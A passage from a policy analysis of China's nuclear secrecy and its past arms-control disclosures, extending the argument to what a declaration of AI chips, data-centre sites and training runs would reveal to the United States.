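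This reasoning assumes that strikes are independent and that a single surviving weapon is enough to deter. Strikes are not really independent, because a fault shared by many missiles could disable them together. This has probably happened in China. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think that camouflage covers over more than 30 silos that spring hid the repairs. One survivor may also be too few to deter. Li cites a classic theory that requires about 100, which at a 5 per cent survival rate would take 2,000 targets, far more than China has. Keeping the total secret would not save a silo that the enemy has already found, so to meet Li's figure China would need better hiding places, more weapons or the ability to launch before the enemy's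 warheads arrive.

### Why 620 warheads are not 620 targets

Kristensen and Korda's SIPRI chapter and the longer study by Kristensen and colleagues both estimate that China has about 620 warheads, compared with SIPRI's figure of 600 for a year earlier. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. China has also built about 350 new missile silos. Of these, 320 are for solid-fuel missiles and are in three fields in the northern deserts: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. The other 30 are for liquid-fuel missiles and are in mountainous areas further south and east. Altogether, China has 475 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), more than either the United States or Russia.

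The 600-target case does not yet describe this force in peacetime. China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, apart from the missiles, at regional sites and a central facility in the Qinling mountains. Kristensen and Korda estimate that perhaps 34 at most are with operational forces. If an attacker destroyed the storage sites without warning and had located 34 separately based weapons, the earlier arithmetic would give it a 17 per cent chance of destroying them all with one warhead each. That is much closer to the small force than to the large one. (Some of the 34 may be at sea, which would make them harder to find.)

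Kristensen and colleagues consider a surprise attack unlikely. They expect tension to rise first, giving China time to fit warheads to missiles. They think even a large nuclear power could not prevent all retaliation, because China's launchers would be in tunnels across vast mountain areas. If they are right, Chinese retaliation is already more certain than Wu described, at least in a crisis that builds slowly.

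Secrecy about which silos are loaded still helps protect China's force, even though commercial satellites can see all three silo fields. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos with missiles. An attacker that does not know which ones are loaded must aim at all 320, whereas one that knows could save up to 220 warheads for other targets. China could announce how many warheads it has without revealing which silos are loaded.

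### Li Bin's four reasons to expect more openness

Li predicted this change in a 2003 book chapter, which Wu summarises in the Carnegie Endowment volume. Li gave four reasons why China would become more open about its nuclear forces:

- As its weapons became harder to destroy, their survival would depend on geographical ambiguity and no longer on quantitative ambiguity.
- Globalisation would make China more transparent in some commercial fields.
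- The internet would make information easier to share.
- High-resolution commercial satellite images would make some kinds of concealment pointless.

He was clearly right about satellites. Kristensen and colleagues now publish a table of China's land-based missile brigades with coordinates for each. Hiding a base has become futile, though its coordinates don't reveal where its mobile launchers would go in a crisis. The internet has also had roughly the effect he expected. In 2014, military enthusiasts noticed that the website of a provincial environmental monitoring centre in Shaanxi listed an inspection connected with the DF-41 missile. Observers took this as the first official Chinese confirmation that the missile existed, and the website soon became inaccessible.

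The commercial prediction has been less accurate in the field where it matters most for weapons. China has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since 2017, although it says the reactors that could produce more are purely civilian.

On Li's main point, China's weapons have become harder to destroy, but its government has not become more open about them. Wu argued for hiding the exact number of weapons because an enemy might use it to disarm China. The silos, tunnels and longer-range submarine missiles have made that kind of attack much less plausible. Yet Beijing has never published how many weapons it has, and Kristensen and colleagues note that it has barely acknowledged the silo fields. Foreign researchers see far more of the force than they did in 2003, mostly because their tools improved and Chinese society opened up.

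### Why the number is still secret

Missile defence is one reason for caution. Missiles that survive a first strike must still get past American interceptors. If 30 survived and the interceptors stopped four out of five, only six would arrive. Uncertainty about the size of the force makes it harder for Washington to judge how many interceptors it needs. Li (2015), in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, wrote that China could answer American defences with a moderate increase in offensive missiles, and that it would not need to enlarge its arsenal if cheaper countermeasures worked. He mentions decoy warheads elsewhere as one such countermeasure.

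According to Li, Chinese experts also worry that precise conventional weapons could threaten China's missiles without an American president having to use nuclear weapons first. The new silo fields seem to reflect this concern, since they lie deeper inland than nearly all other known Chinese ICBM bases and beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles.

China may come to rely on speed more than concealment. The Pentagon thinks China intends to be able to launch its missiles on warning, before an incoming strike destroys them, and says it probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025. Kristensen and colleagues are less sure, and think China may only want the ability to disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis. Either way, China has less need to hide how many missiles it has if it can launch them before the enemy's warheads land.

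These threats are good reasons to hide where mobile launchers are, what silos contain and the technical details of missiles. They explain much less well why China won't give even a rounded total, a disclosure Wu thought harmless when the arsenal was half its present size.

Bureaucratic habit probably explains part of China's secrecy. Besides the outdated rules that Wu described, China lacks procedures for declassifying information, so a secret may stay secret forever. He added that no government agency or military department has an interest in releasing certain information. He proposed a separate military department to handle disclosure, with no role in deciding what to classify.

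Wu thinks military secrecy also partly reflects a closed political culture, in which citizens can't easily force the government to release information. People have complained on Chinese military websites that foreigners sometimes see more than Chinese citizens do. The destroyer *Guangzhou* opened to the Russian public during a visit in 2007 but didn't open to the Chinese public until 2010, a delay that fear of foreign targeting cannot explain.

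Publishing a total near 620 would also lead people to ask why Beijing's undefined "minimum level" had more than doubled in a decade and where it would stop. The purge of the missile force's leadership since 2023 gives officials another reason to avoid scrutiny. No Chinese source offers either explanation, so both are inferences, but they are consistent with a policy that has continued after losing much of its military justification.

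### Does secrecy make rivals assume the worst?

The main objection to secrecy is that it may leave China less safe. An adversary that doesn't know how many weapons China has may prepare for the highest plausible number and build more itself. Tong Zhao, who edited the Carnegie Endowment volume with Li, made part of this argument in the title of an article, "China's silence on nuclear arms buildup fuels speculation on motives" (in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear arsenal* collection). SIPRI warned more broadly in 2021 that secrecy encourages exaggeration and worst-case planning and may damage the security it is supposed to protect.

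American forecasts provide some support for the view that secrecy can lead rivals to overestimate a small nuclear force. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that China had between 150 and 360 warheads and projected more than 800 by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate for that year was in the low 200s. The Pentagon later projected 1,500 warheads by 2035, apparently by extending the recent rate of growth, and has since dropped that figure from its reports. Some American officials have said that China seeks to match the United States, although even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile.

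But some pessimistic forecasts were right. When American agencies said around 2020 that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade, SIPRI replied that many earlier projections had proved exaggerated. China then doubled it in about five years. Secrecy had made a correct warning look like another false alarm. This also hurts China, because foreign analysts who counsel calm will now find it harder to persuade anyone.

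There is less evidence that high estimates lead to a larger American force, which is the last step of the objection. The United States is replacing nearly every part of its nuclear arsenal, but Kristensen and Korda found that its stockpile of usable warheads stayed relatively stable in 2025. Secrecy may have strengthened the case against cuts without yet producing an increase. Its effect would also be hard to separate from that of China's build-up, which would alarm the United States even if China published all the figures.

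Wu replies to this objection that outsiders can estimate the maximum size of China's arsenal. A warhead needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so the amount China has produced limits how many warheads it can have. In 2016 he put that limit at roughly a few hundred, which is why he rejected foreign estimates of up to 3,000.

Part of this reply still holds despite the expansion. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated in 2023 that China had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of separated plutonium in or available for weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think this could support about 1,000 warheads by 2030, but that adding more than 1,000 to today's arsenal by 2035 would require producing more fissile material. An estimate of 3,000 warheads is still not credible.

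Within that limit, however, the stocks are consistent with 300, 620 or 1,000 warheads, and American planners care about the differences between those numbers. SIPRI warns against dividing a stock of material by the amount in a bomb, because designs vary and states keep some material in reserve. Even the current estimate of 620 depends on a judgment about the new silos. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's total with the forces they can see only if they assign up to 160 warheads, about a quarter of the arsenal, to those silos.

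The limit may also rise. China stopped making large amounts of plutonium for weapons by the early 1990s, so Wu could treat the stock as nearly fixed. It is now building two fast-breeder reactors at Xiapu, which by some estimates could yield more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. If 2.9 tonnes is enough for about 1,000 warheads, that would be enough for over 100 more each year. This assumes that China uses the plutonium for weapons and that both reactors work as planned, which breeders elsewhere have often failed to do. Some experts consider breeders a very inefficient way to make bomb material, and at the start of 2026 it was unclear whether the first reactor was generating electricity.

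Wu's reply works only while outsiders can estimate how much nuclear material China has, and China made that harder when it stopped reporting its plutonium to the IAEA. If it resumed the reports, foreign analysts could again estimate the maximum size of its arsenal with more confidence, and the reports would not reveal any missile's location.

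## When China has opened up, and what it received

China's plutonium reports, which stopped after 2017, were one of several disclosures it has made over the past half-century. It has also shown Americans around its nuclear weapons laboratories, accepted international inspectors and told its neighbours how many troops it keeps near their borders. Some of these arrangements still work, and others ended in quarrels. They are better evidence of what China will reveal, and what it hopes to get in return, than official statements are.

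### The weapons laboratories

China made its most sensitive disclosures to the United States. They grew out of scientific visits that began after President Nixon went to Beijing in 1972. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, counts roughly five delegations a year in each direction between 1972 and 1977. Chinese physicists were keen to see American particle accelerators and learn about fusion and lasers. In July 1978 a delegation toured the unclassified parts of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb.

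Six months later, at a banquet in Washington, the director of Los Alamos, Harold Agnew, told a Chinese guest that he was interested in "defense science". Agnew did not know that the guest, Wang Ganchang, had led the experimental work on China's bomb. Agnew was then invited to China. After speaking at a Shanghai university in 1980, he agreed to return only if he could see the nuclear test site at Lop Nur, and he became the first Westerner to visit it. He walked through the tunnels, watched crews drilling and, with permission, took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyse. The rock at a test site affects how strongly an explosion shakes the ground, so knowing its properties helps a distant observer estimate the size of a test.

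Other Americans followed him to the test sites, and some talked with the designers of China's weapons. Wu writes in his Carnegie Endowment chapter that China knew it was giving away intelligence and that some of its visitors were professional intelligence officers. He argues that China let them in because trust was fairly high, and he describes the relationship in the 1980s as a "quasi-alliance".

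In return China gained access to American research, publications and universities. Hecker also credits cooperation with the United States for China's modern system of nuclear regulation and for better protection of its nuclear materials. Most of these benefits came from civilian cooperation, so it is hard to tell what China gained from the visits to weapons sites alone.

The exchanges became a formal programme in the mid-1990s, after the State Department asked the American weapons laboratories to work with their Chinese counterparts on arms control. Prindle, a project manager at Sandia, one of those laboratories, describes the programme in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). She stresses that both sides contributed and that no American money went to China, unlike in a similar programme with Russia. The main project was a demonstration near Beijing of ways to guard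 and count nuclear material. The Chinese provided the building, the material and measuring instruments, and the Americans provided sensors, alarm displays and accounting software.

China set limits even then. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of the seismic signals from mining in both countries. The Chinese institute that had run the nuclear tests declined because it feared the results would help others calculate the size of past explosions. Yet Agnew's rock samples had served much the same purpose. Different officials may simply have decided differently. But by 1996 the Soviet threat that had brought the two countries together was gone, and they had just been through a crisis over Taiwan.

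The programme ended after a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published its findings in May 1999. According to the Arms Control Association's *Cox Panel Charges China With Extensive Nuclear Espionage*, the committee alleged that China had obtained classified information on seven types of American thermonuclear weapon. Beijing called the charges groundless. Some of the American scientists involved were angry too. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* says that elaborate controls had protected American secrets from the start. Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, objected that the committee had not weighed the alleged losses against what the United States gained from the contacts.

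Whether or not the espionage allegations were true, Washington moved first to end the exchange. Congress also barred Chinese military personnel from a long list of American facilities and operations. Wu writes that the United States later tried to revive the laboratory exchanges but could not. They had still not resumed when Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported a proposal by the physicist Hui Zhang to start again with "less sensitive activities". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that nearly two decades of openness had done very little to protect China from American suspicion.

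Visits by senior officials survived better. Between 2005 and 2011 China received two American defence secretaries and a chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the headquarters of its missile force. But a tour of a headquarters reveals much less than a talk with a weapons designer, and China has not since offered foreigners anything like the earlier access.

### Inspectors under a treaty

China has been more willing to accept inspectors than its negotiating positions suggested, as two treaties of the 1990s show. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors into chemical plants. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for inspections at the site of a suspected test. Wu writes that in both negotiations the United States pressed for on-site inspections and China wanted more constraints on them. After the talks, however, the US Senate attached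 limits to inspections when it approved the chemical convention, while the Chinese government and Chinese companies welcomed the inspections.

*China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (Gallagher, 2019) explains why China was cautious about the test ban. China worried that powerful countries would use inspections to spy. It also wanted the treaty's international monitoring system to include imaging satellites, because most countries had few means of their own to detect a secret test. The United States, which already had excellent satellites, called this an unnecessary expense. China complained that the rules would favour the countries that could already detect the most, which is close to its argument about nuclear transparency.

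Medeiros (2001) recalls that when talks on a nuclear test ban began in 1994, the American and Chinese positions appeared irreconcilable, including on inspections and on the use of each country's own intelligence. In the final year of talks, China compromised on the rules for starting an inspection and agreed that governments could cite their own intelligence when requesting one. It also dropped its demands for a linked pledge against first use of nuclear weapons and for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions. China stopped testing when it signed the treaty in 1996.

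Alastair Iain Johnston, an American scholar of Chinese arms control, predicted in 1995 that China would cooperate just enough to improve its image and would avoid a commitment that cut short its nuclear tests. Gallagher thinks he was wrong because Chinese leaders believed that Washington and Moscow were moving towards China's view of nuclear weapons. They also wanted developing countries to regard China as a responsible major power, and testing during the talks hurt it politically.

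China gained some of the standing it wanted, but several of its other hopes were not met. It had expected to work with the United States on keeping old warheads reliable without tests, but Congress blocked this cooperation. It had hoped international pressure would bring India into the treaty, but India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The US Senate refused to ratify the treaty in 1999. China has still kept to its testing moratorium, according to Gallagher and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

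How far China welcomes inspectors is less certain than Wu suggests. He gives no figures, and because the test ban has never entered into force, nobody has inspected China under it. Progress on the monitoring stations is easier to check. The ministry says that China is responsible for 11 of them and a laboratory, and that all but one are complete. Only six had been certified by April 2026, and according to China's State Council Information Office, the first was certified no earlier than December 2016, twenty years after China signed. China has, however, been the second-largest funder of the treaty's preparatory organisation since 2020.

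The chemical convention is the better evidence because inspectors do visit Chinese plants under it. It is also closer to the problem of compute, since many of the sites belong to companies with trade secrets to protect. China accepted those inspections under a treaty it helped write, with an international body in charge and the same rules for every member. The Chinese experts Gallagher describes accept verification more readily under a treaty than as stand-alone "transparency", as does the foreign ministry in its 2026 report.

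### Civilian reactors and foreign technology

The best evidence that China will trade information for material gain comes from its civilian nuclear industry. China wanted American reactor technology, and it had to disclose some nuclear information when the two countries opened talks on nuclear cooperation in 1981. The talks led China to join the IAEA in 1984, Gallagher writes, and membership required it to collect and report sensitive details of its nuclear exports.

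China and the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but Washington would not carry it out in full until China joined the NPT. China's nuclear industry wanted to accept this condition, but the government waited until 1992, after the superpowers had agreed to deep cuts in their arsenals. Gallagher concludes that access to American technology was not enough by itself to persuade China to join. Washington then set more conditions, and President Clinton did not make the certifications needed to put the agreement into effect until January 1998, according to the State Department's *China's Record on Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation*.

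In December of that year China signed an Additional Protocol with the IAEA, a supplementary agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access. It took effect in March 2002, making China the first of the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT to bring such a protocol into force. Signing can't have been a condition of Clinton's certification, which came eleven months before the signing. China may have hoped to protect its new access to technology, or it may have wanted the credit for going first, but the available evidence does not show which.

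The protocol does not open China's weapons programme to inspectors. The NPT does not oblige nuclear powers to put all their facilities under IAEA inspection, so China chooses which ones to submit. According to the foreign ministry, China has now submitted 30, including power and research reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a production line for reactor fuel.

China also opened up outside the nuclear industry. It began regularly reporting economic data that it had previously kept even from its own public, in order to attract foreign capital and qualify for financial aid. In both cases the information was civilian, the reward was concrete, and China wanted to join a system whose members already had to report, so it did not have to accept a special standard.

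Cooperation on civilian nuclear security has also outlasted cooperation between weapons scientists. *Technical cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China* (2011) describes the two countries working together to protect nuclear and radioactive materials under an agreement on peaceful uses of nuclear technology. They opened a joint training centre in 2016. China's foreign ministry says they had held 39 consultations about the centre by the end of 2025, continuing during a trade war and several disputes over Taiwan.

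However, China does not always stay open about civilian matters, and it has stopped reporting plutonium that is officially civilian. Those reports were voluntary, whereas the Additional Protocol is binding, and the reports stopped as China was preparing to expand its arsenal. Beijing, or at least the foreign analysts counting the plutonium, may no longer have seen it as purely civilian.

### Neighbours and missile launches

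In 1996 and 1997 China signed two agreements with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. Under the first, signed in Shanghai, the parties exchange figures on the troops and major weapons they keep within 100 kilometres of their shared borders, the kind of military information China usually guards. The second, signed in Moscow, limits those forces. China accepted this transparency about its capabilities even though Russia had a far larger nuclear arsenal.

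In return, China received the same information and a quieter northern frontier. The agreements were part of a wider settlement. Gallagher writes that China agreed borders with twelve neighbours, often making concessions, and arranged with Russia and other former Soviet states to give notice of large exercises near the border and let the other side observe them. The five governments that signed in Shanghai kept meeting, and in 2001 they founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation with Uzbekistan. The forces China reported faced a former enemy with which it was making peace, and China's nuclear deterrent did not depend on them.

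China and Russia also give each other advance notice of ballistic missile and space rocket launches, under an agreement they signed in 2009 and extended by ten years in December 2020. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it told Washington and other governments before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. It now counts that notice among its confidence-building measures.

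A launch notice gives away little, because early-warning satellites would detect the missile anyway, and it makes it less likely that someone will mistake a test for an attack. But advance notice also lets other countries move ships and aircraft into position to observe, so Wu thought that China should usually announce its tests afterwards. A regular arrangement with the United States would probably be an acceptable risk for China, yet it has preferred to decide each time. At an unofficial US-China meeting in July 2025, participants were still listing launch notifications among possible future steps, according to *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026).

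### When Taiwan gets in the way

China has sometimes stopped sharing information even though revealing it had become no more dangerous. In the early 1990s it reported to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which collects governments' yearly figures on their trade in major weapons, but it then stopped for about a decade. By most accounts it was protesting because the United States had begun to list American arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as a Chinese province. China resumed its reports in 2007, after the American entries had ceased. It objected to what the register implied about Taiwan's status, and its objection had little to do with exposing Chinese weapons.

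In July 2024 China's foreign ministry also suspended its most recent official arms-control talks with the United States, blaming American weapons sales to Taiwan. The ministry's 2026 report lists the United States among the governments it has consulted on arms control since 2022, but the list does not mention the suspension.

Since 1980, either side has cut off military exchanges when it wanted to protest against something the other had done. China did so in 1999 after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade. Gallagher describes a deeper disappointment with the exchanges of the 1990s. American officers gave detailed briefings, offered visits to sensitive sites and expected the same in return. The Chinese let some of them into installations that no American had seen before, but the Americans thought this "minimal and marginal". China was looking for a political return rather than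 information. It wanted movement on Taiwan, export controls and arms sales, and a more equal relationship, but got little of this.

China has refused to join the United States and Russia in three-way talks on nuclear weapons, and New START's expiry in February 2026 has not changed its position. In April the foreign ministry said it was "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" to ask China to take part "at this stage", because its nuclear force is far smaller than the American or Russian one. China wants those two countries to make large, verifiable cuts first, and says all nuclear powers should join multilateral negotiations "when conditions are ripe".

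This wording allows for China to join later but does not say what would persuade it to. Fu Cong set a specific condition in 2020, that the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. The newer wording gives Beijing more freedom either to join sooner or to keep refusing. China does not seem close to changing its mind. Chinese participants in the unofficial talks of July 2025 said that people in China now consider the country's existing arsenal too small even for minimum deterrence, and a government that shares this view is unlikely to accept limits on its arsenal.

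### What the cases have in common

| Case | What China disclosed, and to whom | What it received | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory visits, around 1980 to 1998 | Weapons laboratories, test sites and contact with designers, to the United States | Access to American science and help with guarding nuclear material | No, it ended after the Cox Report |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, signed 1993 | Chemical plants, to international inspectors | The same rules for other members | Yes |
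| Test ban treaty, signed 1996 | Monitoring data, to an international body, and a promise to admit inspectors | Standing, but not the joint projects it wanted | Yes, though the treaty is not in force |
| IAEA membership, 1984, and Additional Protocol, 1998 | Nuclear exports and selected civilian facilities, to the IAEA | Standing and, with other steps, American nuclear cooperation | Yes, but separate plutonium reports stopped after 2017 |
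| Border agreements, 1996 and 1997 | Troops and weapons near the border, to Russia and three Central Asian states | The same information and limits on their forces | Yes, and cooperation widened |
| Launch notices to Russia, 2009 | Missile and space launches | The same notices from Russia | Yes, extended in 2020 |
| Launch notices to others | The missile test of September 2024, to the United States and others | Less risk of a false alarm | China decides case by case |
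| UN arms register | Trade in major weapons, to the UN | Other states' figures | Interrupted for about a decade over Taiwan |
| Arms-control talks with the United States | Explanations of policy | American explanations | China suspended them in 2024 over Taiwan |
| Three-way nuclear talks | Nothing | Nothing | China still refuses |

China evidently accepts transparency in some circumstances. Most of the arrangements that have lasted are binding agreements in which the other members disclose the same things. Arrangements with the United States alone have been fragile, except for the work on civilian nuclear security. China's nuclear deterrent was at stake only in the laboratory visits and the three-way talks. The visits took place when relations were unusually good, and China has refused the talks.

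These conditions tend to occur together, and ten cases are far too few to show which matters most. The border agreements were reciprocal, but China was also on good terms with Russia, and the forces concerned were not nuclear. The IAEA's rules are multilateral, but they also came with access to technology. Any secret exchanges of information, which historians cannot see, might change the pattern.

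China has rarely disclosed information in a direct trade. More often, it has joined institutions that offer members standing and material benefits, and accepted the reporting that comes with membership. Its effort to obtain American reactor technology came closest to a direct trade, but even then China took eleven years from the first talks to join the NPT, and it also wanted the superpowers to cut their arsenals. A foreign government that offered chips in return for a list of data centres would be proposing a more abrupt exchange than any China is known to have accepted.

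### Does China open only what costs it little?

A sceptic could explain most of this record more simply by saying that China reveals what gives little away and finds a principle to justify hiding the rest. Many of the disclosures did give little away. China chooses which nuclear facilities it submits to the IAEA, and other countries can see its missile launches for themselves. In March 2026, as evidence of its restraint, the foreign ministry took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to a nuclear plant in Chongqing that China had never finished building. China's refusal of the seismic study in 1996 also fits this explanation, since the study was the only proposal Prindle mentions that might have exposed past weapons tests.

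The test ban is harder to explain this way, because by signing it China gave up tests it still wanted for developing lighter warheads. But that loss came from the ban on testing, and the treaty's monitoring revealed comparatively little. A government might accept a painful limit on its weapons and still refuse to reveal how many it has.

The laboratory visits are the strongest counter-example because what China gave up was the information itself. It knowingly let American intelligence officers meet its weapons designers while its arsenal was small and vulnerable, which is when, according to the doctrine, a weak state has most reason for secrecy. The visits may have been worthwhile for China because it was getting help against the Soviet Union and access to American science, but that would still mean China will reveal sensitive things for a large enough return.

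China withdrew to register a protest, and the risks of disclosure don't explain the timing of its withdrawals either. Reporting its arms trade to the UN was no riskier after the United States began to list sales to Taiwan, and talking to American diplomats was no riskier in July 2024 than a month earlier. A low-risk disclosure is convenient for protest because China also loses little by ending it.

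Both explanations therefore seem to hold. The harm that exposure could do appears to limit what China will show, and that limit has been much tighter since 1999 than it was in the 1980s. Within it, politics seems to determine when China opens up and when it stops. An arrangement that Beijing could end at any time would be vulnerable to the next quarrel over Taiwan, even if the information shared under it were harmless.

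## What a compute declaration would reveal, and who would gain

If fear of exposure limits what China will disclose, much depends on what Washington would learn from a list of chips, sites and training runs. Satellite images already show some of this information. Some of the rest could embarrass Beijing in a way that a count of warheads would not, because many of China's best AI chips probably entered the country in breach of American export rules. If the United States had to declare the same things, it might reveal more valuable secrets than China would.

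### A floor and a ceiling for monitoring

States could save enormous sums by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse unrestricted inspections because inspectors would see much more than compliance. They express this transparency-security tradeoff in a formal model. The usual explanation, that each state fears the other would cheat, is incomplete in their view because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

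In the model, state A wants to prevent state B from building up its arms. In each round A either takes some costly action against B, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers to settle their dispute. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to spend money on arming in secret. An attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, and if it succeeds, A learns of it at once. If it fails, A still notices the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. But openness may also improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race and worsen B's.

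A deal has to pass two tests. The first is that B must not want to cheat. Leaving out the discounting of future rewards, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here S is what the deal is worth to the two sides together, G is what B would gain by becoming newly armed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the chance that A discovers the cheating, multiplied by the largest reward B could lose. If λ is 0.2, G is 10 and k is 0.4, cheating is worth 1.6 to B. A then needs a 25 per cent chance of noticing a failed attempt if the deal is worth 4, and a 75 per cent chance if it is worth 2.

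The second test is that A must not want to exploit what it sees. The more intrusive the monitoring, the more A would gain by breaking the deal and attacking. At some point, A's expected gain from conflict plus what B could get by shutting out the inspectors and arming openly exceeds the total value of peace, so no division of that value can satisfy both.

The first test therefore sets the minimum level of monitoring, and the second sets the maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, and A's own spies and satellites can't provide the minimum, no level of monitoring works. In the example, A might need a 75 per cent chance of detection, while any access that gave it more than 50 per cent would also let it learn how to defeat B. The two would fail to agree even though both would be better off with a deal. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results hold when both sides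 can arm, as China and the United States can.

Their history of the years between the world wars describes a fear much like a weaker state's fear of exposure. Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because some of its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", in the Admiralty's words, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". The government worried less that the shortages would invite a German attack than that France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, because spies and newspapers could count hulls in a shipyard and no country had to admit inspectors.

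The ceiling also depends on how much harm leaders think disclosure would do. The Soviet Union long resisted inspections of its missile plants, then accepted them in the 1987 treaty that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. The proposed inspections had become less intrusive by then, but Coe and Vaynman also report that Soviet leaders had decided their military was mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Beijing could likewise lower its estimate of the harm, since Wu Riqiang attributes much of its secrecy to habit.

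### Easy to count, hard to tell apart

The tradeoff is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two properties. One is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else an inspector would learn. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so inspectors at a reactor learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. That helps explain why so many states have admitted them.

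Technologies that are widely used, and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control. They place five technologies there, including cyber weapons, drones and spacecraft since about 1970. The only arms-control agreement they find in the zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Talks on anti-satellite weapons show why other attempts failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the disclosures involved could "create an unacceptable risk".

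Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join this group. An inspector would have to examine a system's inner workings to learn whether its purpose was military, and might also discover a good deal about other weapons and products. They think this would obstruct agreement even if China caught up with the United States, which suggests that parity might not make Beijing more open.

However, they did not test the forecast on chips. They excluded microprocessors because a component is not a weapon, and they say that the lack of treaties on such components may only mean that states had little to gain from limiting them. The parts of a compute declaration also seem to belong in different categories. A large AI data centre is fairly easy to recognise, much as a battleship was, and a state that declares all its AI chips doesn't need to sort the military ones from the civilian. Only the record of what the chips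 computed falls clearly into the dead zone.

### What each item would give away

The table compares what American analysts can find out about China now with what they would learn from a truthful declaration. No Chinese official has published such an assessment, so the harms in the last column are inferences.

| Item declared | What the United States can already find out | What it would newly learn | Likely harm to China |
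|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | A rough share, from customs records, company reports and China's published totals | A figure in a defined unit that includes smuggled and military chips | A weaker bargaining position, and possibly tighter export controls |
| Chip types and serial numbers | Huawei's approximate output and a very wide estimate of smuggling | The exact mix of Chinese and foreign chips, with clues to who sold the foreign ones | Exposure of smugglers and their customers, and tighter export controls |
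| Site locations | Most sites above about 10 megawatts, unless someone has disguised them | Small or hidden sites, and the number of chips at every site | Easier targeting and sabotage |
| Workloads | Published models and what companies choose to say | The size, length and perhaps purpose of training runs | Loss of technical secrets and military plans |

Total compute would probably be the least damaging thing for China to declare. Washington already believes that China is far behind, and a figure within the range of existing estimates would change few minds. Beijing might still dislike the consequences of any number it gave, because American officials could cite a low one as proof that export controls work and should stay, or a high one as proof that chips are leaking through and the controls need tightening. But if officials can use either number to justify export controls, they can pursue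 that policy without a Chinese declaration.

A register of chips by type and serial number is more dangerous for China, and it has no close parallel in nuclear arms control. China builds its own warheads, so listing them would not identify a foreign supplier. But Epoch AI's median estimate implies that roughly a third of China's compute consists of smuggled chips. The manufacturer's sales records should show who first bought each one, so an investigator with the serial number could start from that buyer and look for the middleman. Zhou Bo compares disclosure to a confession, and listing smuggled chips would almost literally be one. China could leave them off the register, but its declaration would then be false from the start.

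The register could also weaken China's domestic chip industry. Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory, and a count of its chips by year of manufacture would help Washington estimate how much of that memory is left. American officials could then judge which further restriction would hurt most.

Declaring the address of a large site would add almost nothing to what satellites can already show. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably pick out undisguised data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every one below it, though the sample contained only four smaller ones. The rooftop coolers of a site with 1,000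 H100s look like those of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

China's less efficient chips make its sites somewhat easier to find. Huawei's data centre at Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and at that rate a 10-megawatt site holds only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. Electricity records could reveal some smaller sites, because data centres draw a steady load day and night, but a foreign government would need Chinese utilities to hand over the records. A declaration would therefore reveal most about small sites, any sites the armed forces have disguised, and the number of chips inside buildings that analysts have seen only from above. Vaynman and Volpe warn that a rival could use such information to choose wartime targets or plan peacetime sabotage.

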